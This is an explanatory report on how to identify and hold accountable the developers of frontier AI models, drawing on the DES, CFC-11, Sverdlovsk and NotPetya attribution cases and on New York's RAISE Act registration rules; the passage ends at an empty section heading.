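# Tracking who develops frontier AI

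## What tracking developers of frontier AI involves

Tracking the developers of frontier AI means finding out which organisations build the most capable general-purpose AI models, keeping that knowledge current, and connecting a particular model or incident to the organisation behind it. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable models at a given time, so a model can stop being frontier AI because a rival developer has released a better one.

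People want information about frontier AI developers for three reasons. First, a person harmed by a model, or a court hearing that person's complaint, needs to know whom to hold responsible. Second, voters and journalists cannot debate a company's plans if they do not know what it is building. Third, countries and rival firms need the information to cooperate with one another. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, would like the labs to agree on a ceiling for how intelligent their systems may become, and to raise it only once the safeguards for the next level are ready. Such an agreement needs a list of parties, because a lab left out of it could exceed the limit without breaking any promise.

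### Basic terms

A developer is the organisation that trains a model. A deployer is an organisation that puts a model to use, whether or not it also trained the model, so a hospital that runs a chatbot on another organisation's model is a deployer. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, makes a similar distinction in its database of AI companies. Epoch includes firms that treat training their own models as a core business priority, and puts application makers such as Anysphere and Perplexity, which build on other companies' models, in a different category.

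A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out computing time in them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. All but Meta are major cloud providers. A parent company owns the lab or subsidiary that does the training. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta. The lab cannot use all of its parent's chips. Google, for example, rents many of its chips to other firms or keeps them for other internal work.

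Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Users of a closed model can only send requests to computers that the developer or its partners control. The Chinese company Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a closed model. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot began selling access on 23 October 2026 through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. The difference matters a lot for tracking because once the weights are out, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and rename it, and the developer has no record of what they do with it.

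Two measures of computing are common. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Some legislators use thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to determine which developers have legal duties. The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures a stock of chips in units of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, it uses 16-bit performance. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the performance of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

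The total computation a developer performs depends on both its computing capacity and how long it uses that capacity. An H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a developer runs 30,000 of them for 100 days at 40% of that peak, the total is 30,000 × 100 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14, or about 10^26 FLOP. A smaller fleet could reach the same total by running for longer, so a chip count alone doesn't show whether a developer has crossed a threshold.

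### From the chip maker to the end user

Claude, the family of models that Anthropic develops, makes a useful example because Anthropic has described most of the steps itself.

Tracking developers of frontier AI starts with chips. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on three main kinds: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs (Anthropic, 2026). Each kind has its own suppliers. For example, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

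Other companies mostly house and power the chips Anthropic uses. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips covered by those deals. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, now earns more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. Someone who assumed that a SpaceX data center was running SpaceX's own models could therefore easily be wrong.

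Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among these chips and clouds, so Claude is not made in any one building. The company also plans data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct, but here too other firms will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. Anthropic will lease what it needs for $125.2 billion over five years.

Some of the same companies also sell access to the developers' models. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, services where business customers pick a model and pay the cloud provider to use it. Anthropic records the full amount the clouds bill as its own revenue and lists their share as a sales cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* attributes this to Anthropic's position that it is the primary provider and the clouds are distribution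 channels. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Claude through Bedrock, the bank is the deployer. Its customers see only the bank's logo, its bill comes from Amazon, and the chips may belong to any of several companies.

The companies along this route can have more than one role. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, compete with it, have invested in it and buy its products, a relationship that Anthropic calls "multifaceted and complex" in the prospectus. A label such as "cloud provider" therefore describes a company's role at one step in one chain, and the same company may be a developer elsewhere.

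### Keeping a list and tracing a harm

Keeping a current list of developers is work to do before anything goes wrong. Epoch AI maintains a list that covers each company's revenue, funding, staff numbers and computing costs. It collects these figures from company announcements, executives' statements and press reports, and rates each one "Confident" or "Likely" depending on the source and how specific the report was. It also warns that companies sometimes make false claims.

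Such a list fails mainly by leaving companies out. Epoch AI chooses companies that have models near the frontier or matter most commercially, but it has no formal criteria for inclusion. It has left out Alibaba, which it considers of high interest, because too little data is available. In its notes, Epoch AI warns against treating a company's absence from the list as evidence that it is not a serious developer.

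Lists also go out of date. The market research firm IDC (2026) reported in May 2026 that Elon Musk's AI company xAI would become part of SpaceX. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described SpaceX as xAI's owner, and by September Epoch AI was listing the lab as SpaceXAI. Anthropic was a private company until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors and regulators can expect far more regular disclosure from a listed company than from a private one.

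Tracing a harm works in the opposite direction from tracking developers. The investigator starts with one event and works back to whoever was behind it, using server logs, contracts, billing records and tests on the model itself. A good list of developers narrows the field of candidates, and an investigator who has samples of every major developer's models can compare the evidence with them. But the list doesn't show which customer ran which model at a given time. The characteristic error in tracing is blaming the wrong organisation, which is usually worse for everyone involved than a gap in a database.

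### The five links

To get from a harm to someone who can answer for it, an investigator has to establish five things:

1. The event: what happened, when, and to whom.
2. The model: which model, in which version, produced the output or took the action.
3. The developer: which organisation trained that model.
4. The legal entity: which registered company can sign a contract, hold a licence or answer a lawsuit on the developer's behalf.
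5. The accountable people: who made the relevant decisions, or had the power to stop them.

Each of these can be certain while the next remains unknown. Suppose that an AI assistant at a small accounting firm pays a batch of forged invoices. The firm knows exactly when this happened but not which model was involved, because it bought the assistant from a software vendor under the vendor's brand. The vendor checks its logs and finds that the assistant was running an open-weight model, which the vendor had downloaded under an unfamiliar name from a public website. The model is now known, but its developer is not, because somebody may have altered and renamed it before the vendor found it. If tests then point to a particular lab, the lab's name may be only a brand, and the accounting firm's lawyers have to find the company registered behind it, possibly in another country. After identifying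 the company, they would still need to find out who approved the release.

Identifying the legal entity behind a developer can be difficult with famous companies too. According to IDC, Musk used the name SpaceXAI for SpaceX and xAI combined, but Epoch AI uses it in its tables for the AI lab alone. A complaint addressed to "SpaceXAI" could be meant for either.

The last two links are unusually clear for Anthropic, because American companies must file a long disclosure document before they first sell shares to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal name as Anthropic, PBC, a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware, and lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. It takes longer to work out who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, can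 generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A single special share, which a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold, carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to stockholders.

After reading the whole filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will take over only once enough founders have left. This is one commentator's interpretation, and it is in tension with the trust's power to appoint most of the directors. Although Anthropic has published its voting arrangements in detail, a careful reader still had to interpret them to say who is in charge.

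### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Three American companies had the leading models in November 2026. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a weekly review, lists the newest as Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion Sol from OpenAI, and Neon and the smaller Hydrogen from Google. Astra matched Fable on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. A list of frontier developers should also include Meta and SpaceXAI, if only for their resources. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) covers their labs along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Epoch AI believes these five had the most computing capacity of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026.

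All five are American, which Epoch AI says largely reflects how far its research has progressed and its greater familiarity with the US industry. Its definition of a frontier developer also includes labs that have less computing power but compete globally on capability, such as the leading Chinese labs.

Those labs mostly release open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (weights) and at launch overtook Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 and Meta's Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Willison noted that it scored 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The American companies have released stronger models since. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models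 and Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind.

The gap depends on what one measures. On cybersecurity skills, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's comparison, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. That comparison dates from 16 October, a week before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Ranking developers by revenue would put Moonshot far lower than ranking them by their models' scores.

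Some well-funded labs would not appear in any ranking of models because they have released none. The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) that the chip maker Nvidia bought a stake of undisclosed size in July 2026, when SSI was valued at $32 billion and had no product or revenue. SSI said the money would let it multiply its computing power tenfold within twelve months. In August, Globes put SSI's total funding at $7 billion and suggested that a first model was close, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). As of October, FutureSearch, a forecasting service, had found no public models from SSI, Ineffable Intelligence or AMI Labs. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI have released models, but these perform well below the leaders.

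Most of these labs may never reach the frontier. SSI is the hardest to judge because outsiders have no model to test and can only look at its funding, chips and announcements.

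## Past harms whose source was hard to name

Investigators had trouble identifying the source of the harm in four cases, which involved a pregnancy drug, a banned gas, an anthrax outbreak and a cyberattack. The missing link between the harm and its source differed in each case, as did the evidence that eventually established it. For most of the drug's victims, nobody ever established that link, and the courts had to decide whether to require it.

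### DES: a known drug from an unknown maker

British researchers first made diethylstilbestrol (DES), an artificial form of the hormone oestrogen, in the late 1930s and never patented it, so any drug company could produce it. In 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began letting companies sell it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and within about five years new makers no longer had to apply for approval. The drug did not prevent miscarriages, as William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago showed in 1953, according to *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*, a history of the main lawsuit in Arizona State University's online collection. Doctors kept prescribing DES for another 18 years.

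In the late 1960s Arthur Herbst of Massachusetts General Hospital saw five teenagers with a vaginal cancer very unusual at their age. He and other researchers linked the disease to DES that the patients' mothers had taken while pregnant, and in November 1971 the FDA banned its use in pregnancy. Identifying the product had taken 24 years, and identifying the company that made a particular pill was much harder.

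About 200 companies made the drug DES, according to Justice Mosk's opinion in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court decision that first offered victims a way around having to identify the manufacturer. Later estimates were closer to 300. The companies all used the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. A 1981 law review note, *Market Share Liability Adopted To Overcome Defendant Identification Requirement in DES Litigation*, lists about 70 trade names for the drug and describes how the loss of pharmacy and medical records made the manufacturer even harder to identify.

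Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, points out that the pills came in various colours, shapes and sizes, some with lettering, so a saved pill could sometimes have identified its maker. But the mothers had swallowed the pills, and the cancer took at least ten to twelve years to appear. By then many of the women could not remember which pharmacy they had used, let alone which brand.

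Judith Sindell sued eleven drug companies after surgeons removed a malignant tumour from her bladder. The trial court dismissed her case because she could not say which company had made the DES her mother took. Only five of the companies were still involved when the case reached California's highest court.

American law already had a few ways to deal with an unidentified defendant, and Mosk went through them. The best known came from a 1948 case in which two hunters had fired at the same moment in the direction of a third, and a shot hit him in the eye. The court required each of the two to prove that the shot was not his. That rule was fair to the two hunters, who were both in court, but much less fair to five companies out of 200, since the company that made the pill might well not be among the five.

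Another rule makes people jointly liable if they plan a wrong together. Mosk did not think the DES companies had a common plan. They had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but companies in most industries do that. Sindell's lawyers also cited a case about blasting caps that had injured 13 children. The six manufacturers in that case made up almost the whole American industry and had handed some of their safety work to a trade association. The DES makers had not done this, and there were far too many of them for the same reasoning to apply.

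Mosk counted sales instead of companies. Sindell's lawyers said Eli Lilly and five or six other firms had made 90% of the DES on the market. If she proved this at trial and had sued all of them, there would be only a 10% chance that the company responsible was missing from the case, even though most of the makers were. The court therefore held that a victim must sue the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each of those makers then owes damages in proportion to its sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pill. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it did not make DES until after she was born.

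The idea came largely from an article that Naomi Sheiner wrote as a law student. She suggested that the companies in court should account for at least 75 to 80% of the market. The court thought this too strict but set no figure of its own. Mosk returned to the question in 1985, in a case against a manufacturer with 10% of national sales, and the court held that this share was not enough.

In 1980, the court ruled by four votes to three that Sindell could take her case to trial. It did not find that any company owed her money.

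### Dividing the damages by market share

Suppose a jury values one woman's injuries at $1 million. Company A sold 40% of the DES that pregnant women took, B sold 25%, C sold 15%, and small firms sold the remaining 20%. She sues A, B and C and collects $400,000 from A, $250,000 from B and $150,000 from C, for a total of $800,000. She can't recover the other $200,000 because the small firms have closed or a court in her state has no power over them.

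The 1980 opinion left it unclear who should bear that loss. If the three companies were jointly liable, the plaintiff could collect the full $1 million from any one of them, including C. Or a court could scale up their shares to cover all the damages, and C would pay 15/80 of $1 million, or $187,500. In 1988 the California Supreme Court rejected both options and limited each company to its own share. A victim in California therefore recovers in full only if every maker is in court, which is practically impossible with 200 makers.

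The argument for charging C, which probably did not make the pill that harmed this woman, is that over many cases each company pays for about as much harm as it caused. Suppose that 1,000 women have identical injuries worth $1 million each, and that all DES was equally dangerous. A's pills harmed about 400 of them, so A caused about $400 million of damage. Under the market-share rule, A pays 40% of each of the 1,000 judgments, which also comes to $400 million, though some of that money goes to women whom other companies harmed.

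A company's total payments match the harm it caused only if no victim can identify the maker, or if identification is equally common for every company. Suppose 100 of A's victims find old prescriptions with A's name on them and sue it alone for full damages. A pays them $100 million, plus 40% of the other 900 judgments, or $360 million. Unless the court adjusts the shares, A pays $460 million in total for $400 million of harm.

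Justice Frank Richardson, who wrote the dissent, thought the majority had abandoned a basic requirement of the law. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. In the invented example, there is only a 40% chance that even A, the largest company, caused the plaintiff's injury, and an 85% chance that C did not. Mosk's argument about totals does not answer this objection, because a trial is about one person's injury, but it does explain why he was willing to overlook the objection. The women had done nothing wrong, while the companies allegedly had, and the companies had helped make proof impossible by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear.

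Richardson's other complaints included unequal treatment. Only companies that a Californian court could reach would pay. A woman who knew which company made her mother's pill could sue only that company, and would get nothing if it was bankrupt, but a woman who did not know could collect from several. Richardson also feared that companies would hold back useful medicines, and thought the legislature should decide such a large change.

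Richardson and the majority also started from different accounts of what the companies had done. He described DES as a drug that had reached the market after careful testing. Sindell's complaint alleged that its makers had not tested it for safety, and Rostron writes that none of them checked its effects on fetuses, although six months of tests on mice would have revealed the cancer risk. The court was ruling on whether the case could go ahead, so no jury had yet decided between these accounts.

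### New York's rule

Many women in New York discovered their DES injuries after the deadline for suing, and in 1986 the state legislature gave them an extra year. Nearly 500 DES cases were pending there by the time the state's highest court ruled in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*. Chief Judge Wachtler (1989) adopted market-share liability for these cases but gave a different justification for it.

In California, a company's payments were supposed to match the harm its own pills had caused. That required knowing its share of the market in the right place and at the right time, which California's courts spent years trying to determine. One Los Angeles judge heard more than four weeks of evidence and concluded that the data did not exist. The California courts eventually used national sales instead. Wachtler used national sales from the start and accepted that a company's payments would not match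 the harm it had done in New York. Each company would pay for the risk it had created for the public as a whole.

This led the court to deny companies a defence available in California. Suppose C shows that its tablets were red, and the woman's mother is certain that hers were white. C would drop out of the case in California but still pay in New York, because the colour of its tablets has no bearing on how much risk it created. Wachtler called it a "windfall" for a company to escape liability because it had made a more recognisable pill. A company could avoid liability only by proving that it had never sold DES for use in pregnancy.

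| | Share of sales | California | California, if C proves the pill was not its own | New York, with the same proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 40% | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| B pays | 25% | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| C pays | 15% | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| The victim receives | | $800,000 | $650,000 | $800,000 |
| The victim loses | | $200,000 | $350,000 | $200,000 |

Judge Mollen agreed with using national market shares but dissented on this point. He would have released C from liability and made the remaining companies jointly liable, so that the victim was fully compensated. Wachtler replied that under Mollen's rule a small company with a plain-looking pill could pay for every DES injury in the state, while a big company with a memorable pill paid little. He admitted that his own rule did not logically connect liability to causation in an individual case.

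Other states divided the damages differently. Washington presumes that the companies in court have equal market shares until they prove otherwise. If A, B and C are the only defendants, each starts at 33.3%. If C then proves that its share was 15% and the others can prove nothing, A and B pay 42.5% each and the victim recovers in full. Companies that kept poor records therefore pay for the absent ones. Wisconsin asks the jury to judge how much risk each company created, with market share as one consideration among several. Wachtler thought this the most refined approach but did not want hundreds of juries each assessing scores of companies. The highest courts of Iowa and Missouri refused to give these plaintiffs any remedy.

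### Why most courts kept the rule for interchangeable products

The calculation works only if every company's product is equally dangerous. If two companies each sell half of a drug's supply, and one company's version injures twice as many users as the other's, that company causes two thirds of the injuries but pays for only half of them. The safer company pays for the other half, though it caused only a third, so the rule rewards the more dangerous company.

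Courts usually say that the product must be "fungible", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Rostron found them using the word for products that do the same job, products that look the same, and products that carry the same risk. A manufacturer can be hard to identify when products look alike or do the same job, but its sales are a fair measure of the harm it did only when the products carry equal risk. DES passed this test because its chemistry was the same whatever the colour of the pill.

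Few other products have passed. By 2004, Rostron could find reported cases involving only five, and courts disagreed about some of them: mineral spirits, a petrol additive, a childhood vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads.

The clearest refusal came in a gun case, *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 2001. Relatives of people killed with handguns had sued 49 manufacturers, alleging that their careless distribution supplied an illegal market. Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, joined them. Nobody ever found the gun. A federal jury put the damages to Fox and his mother at $4 million and held three manufacturers responsible, each in proportion to its share of the national handgun market: 0.23% for American Arms, 6.03% for Beretta and 6.80% for Taurus. Together they owed $522,000, which would have left Fox and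 his mother without 87% of their damages. That gap is far bigger than in the invented DES case because the three companies made up so little of the market.

They lost even that basis for recovery on appeal. The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether state law allowed it. That court answered that the manufacturers did not owe these victims the duty they claimed, and that market shares would be the wrong measure anyway. Guns differ from one another, and investigators can often tell which company made the one that fired. More importantly, the complaint was about careless selling, and the companies did not all sell in the same way. A company with a large market share might have been more careful about its dealers than a smaller one. The court also held that losing evidence is not enough to justify such an unusual rule, and it listed earlier refusals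 to apply the rule to lead paint, breast implants and cigarettes. AI models would raise the same difficulty because their risk differs from one developer to the next.

Rostron argues that courts gave up too early, because if sales are a poor measure of risk, they could use a better one. For example, police trace some guns to their manufacturers, so a court could divide the untraced shootings among manufacturers in the same proportions as the traced ones. Rostron was not neutral, having worked on the plaintiffs' side in several gun cases. The proposal also assumes that traced guns are typical of untraced ones, which would need evidence. Still, it points to a real difference between the cases, since only the DES plaintiffs had a reliable number for each company's contribution to the harm.

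### CFC-11: a banned gas from an unknown place

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010. They report their own production to the treaty's secretariat, and according to those reports, the world had made almost none since 2006.

Measurements of the air did not match the reports. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that after 2012 the amount of the gas in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had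 grown, so the source was probably in the north. They warned that changes in upper-atmosphere circulation could account for up to half of the apparent rise.

At this stage it was still unclear which country the CFC-11 was coming from and who was producing it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to question people in the Chinese foam industry. *Blowing It*, published in July 2018, reported evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces that they were using CFC-11. This was good evidence that the gas was in use, but it could not show how much of the global rise came from China.

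Rigby and colleagues estimated the emissions in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). Because CFC-11 is the same whoever makes it, they traced its source using the wind rather than the gas itself. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma measure the air many times a day, and the readings jump when polluted air arrives. Using weather models, the researchers worked out where the air had been before each jump and which pattern of emissions on the ground would best explain all the readings.

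They found that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes either way is one standard deviation, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true increase was between 4,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year. The increase accounts for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not tell whether the rest also came from China or from somewhere unmonitored, because large parts of the world have no suitable station nearby.

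About seven years passed between the start of the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the naming of a region, and for most of that time nobody had published evidence of a rise. China's government inspected factories and promised tougher enforcement. It reported finding far less illegal production than the stations' measurements implied, so much of the gas still has no named producer. But *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021) reported that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, in a single year, returning to about their level before the rise. Knowing the region was enough to put pressure on the one government that could act there, even though the stations' evidence could not have supported a court case against a particular factory.

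### Sverdlovsk: an outbreak with a false explanation

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but people can catch it from infected meat or, much more rarely, by breathing in the spores. Soviet officials blamed meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility in the city. If the agencies were right, the Soviet Union was probably breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed.

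Everyone agreed that the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk was anthrax, but it was unclear how the disease had reached the victims. The answer would determine whether a few people selling bad meat or the Soviet military were responsible. The KGB made this harder to settle by confiscating hospital records, but two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979* (1993), which they published with American colleagues, showed that the worst damage was in the lymph nodes of the chest and the tissue between the lungs, where inhaled spores do their harm. Bad meat would have damaged the gut first.

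The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, but not where the spores had come from. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) traced them to the military facility. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the Soviet account plausible, took a team to the city in 1992, when Russia allowed it. They interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to work out where the victims had lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from the facility to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, sheep and cows had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away.

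Weather records showed a wind blowing along that line on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A shipment might reach one neighbourhood or one factory canteen, but that would not explain why animals also died in villages downwind of the city.

In May 1992, Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979. The admission took 13 years, and a full published case took 15. The evidence about who was responsible is still weak. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it, but he was not there, and no public trial ever tested his account.

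### NotPetya: governments that named a culprit

On 27 June 2017, malicious software that researchers called NotPetya began destroying data on computers in Ukraine. It had arrived in a routine update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes, and it spread through company networks to the rest of the world. Its victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

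Investigators had the software within hours and soon found how it had got in, but they did not know who had sent it. The program displayed a ransom demand, as criminals' software does, but victims who paid could not get their files back, which suggested that the attackers wanted to do damage. Within days, ESET, a Slovak security company, connected the attack to a group that had attacked Ukraine before, because the tools and methods were similar. Such similarities are useful but not conclusive, since attackers can copy one another's code. Ukraine's security service accused Russia at the beginning of July.

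Nearly eight months after the attack, on 15 February 2018, the British government said that the Russian military was responsible. Its National Cyber Security Centre had assessed this as "almost certainly" true. The White House made the same accusation that day in a one-paragraph statement, and several allies supported it. Russia denied the accusation. The accusing governments published almost no evidence. They may have had a good reason, because explaining how an intelligence agency knows something can end its ability to find out more. But readers who did not already trust the British and American governments had little cause to believe them.

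More detail came in October 2020, a little over three years after the attack, when American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455, part of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. The indictment names them and describes what several allegedly did, including helping to write parts of NotPetya. The charges remain unproven, since Russia does not extradite its citizens and no court has examined the evidence.

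The United States cited NotPetya when it imposed sanctions on the GRU in March 2018, and the European Union followed in 2020. There is little sign that this changed the unit's behaviour. The same indictment accuses it of attacking websites in Georgia in 2019, well after the governments had publicly blamed it for NotPetya.

The attribution had a clearer effect on insurance. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for its losses, and several insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them, holding that the exclusion did not cover an attack on an accounting software company, whether or not a government was behind it. The parties settled in January 2024. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to explicitly exclude serious state-backed attacks from cyber policies, so a payout under those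 policies can depend on who is named as the attacker. It had also told them to set out how they would decide who was behind an attack.

### What made attribution possible

| Case | What was missing | Time until someone supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| DES | The company that made the pill | Never, for most victims |
| CFC-11 | The country and the producers | About 7 years for the region; many producers still unknown |
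| Sverdlovsk | How the disease spread, and from where | 13 years to an admission, 15 to a published case |
| NotPetya | The attacker | 8 months to official statements, 3 years to named officers |

DES and CFC-11 were both hard to trace because each was the same product whoever made it. Researchers could still locate the source of the CFC-11 from wind patterns, because its makers kept releasing it while the stations were measuring. Investigators had no equivalent way to identify who made a DES pill swallowed in 1951.

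Delay alone did not make a source untraceable either. Meselson's team started work 13 years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak and still succeeded, because families remembered where their relatives had worked, an archive had kept the weather records and two doctors had saved tissue. A DES daughter might start looking after a similar delay and find nothing. People had thrown away the pharmacy's records because they had no reason to think the brand would matter.

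Official accounts also obscured the source of some harms. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, Russia denied launching the NotPetya cyberattack, and countries' reports showed almost no production of CFC-11. Investigators traced these harms using evidence that the responsible party did not control: tissue samples that the KGB had failed to find, copies of the software on victims' computers, and air samples from South Korea and Japan.

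## Laws that make developers register

Lawmakers can require AI developers to identify themselves before anything goes wrong, which avoids part of the problem DES victims faced. New York has tried this with a list of companies, and the European Union with a list of models. Both lists start from what companies report about themselves, so, like the CFC-11 production reports, they can miss what companies don't report.

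### How a company joins New York's list

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), was signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, and she signed a rewritten version in March 2026. Section 1428 covers registration, and its full text is in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a "large frontier developer" may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model anywhere in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the oversight office's costs.

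A company therefore has to work out whether it is a large frontier developer. Under the definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act, it has to file if all of these are true:

1. It has a general-purpose model, meaning one that learned from broad data and can adapt to many different tasks.
2. Training that model took more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer added later.
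3. The company itself trained the model or began to, and used or intends to use that much computing.
4. The company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner.
5. Somebody is developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in New York.

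The words "intends to use" mean the act can cover a company whose training run is still far below 10^26 operations. New York's universities are exempt for academic research, and so is Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. The act also excludes government agencies, since its definition of a "person" covers only individuals and nongovernmental bodies.

In a short statement, the developer gives its identity, every name it does business under, its main address and the address of each office in New York. It also names a contact for government inquiries and two substitutes. The list of business names would clear up the confusion over "SpaceXAI".

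The developer also has to list owners in the statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, it must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did in the past five years. A beneficial owner is the person or entity that ultimately owns a stake, even if the paperwork names someone else. If the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, it must name only those who own 50% or more. For a lab inside a big listed company, such as Google DeepMind, that identifies little beyond the parent.

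Anthropic's filing date determines which owners it had to list. New York opened registration on 10 November 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later. A filing between those dates had to list every holder of 5% or more, while a later one had to list only holders of at least half the company, and there may be none. The company that holds the co-founders' special share may be an exception, but the act does not define "interest", so it is unclear whether voting power counts. Researchers can find some of the missing information in securities disclosures, because US securities law requires most investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose them.

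A statement is valid for two years. The developer has to file a new one sooner if the model changes owner or anything material in the statement changes. If the register had existed earlier in 2026, xAI would have had to file again when it became part of SpaceX. People who run private databases get no such notice and have to find out from the news.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It might also publish their owners, which the act neither requires nor excludes. A journalist could try requesting a developer's full disclosure statement under New York's public records law. The act exempts incident reports and risk assessments from that law but not disclosure statements, although the records law has its own general exceptions, including one for trade secrets.

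### What a year of not filing costs

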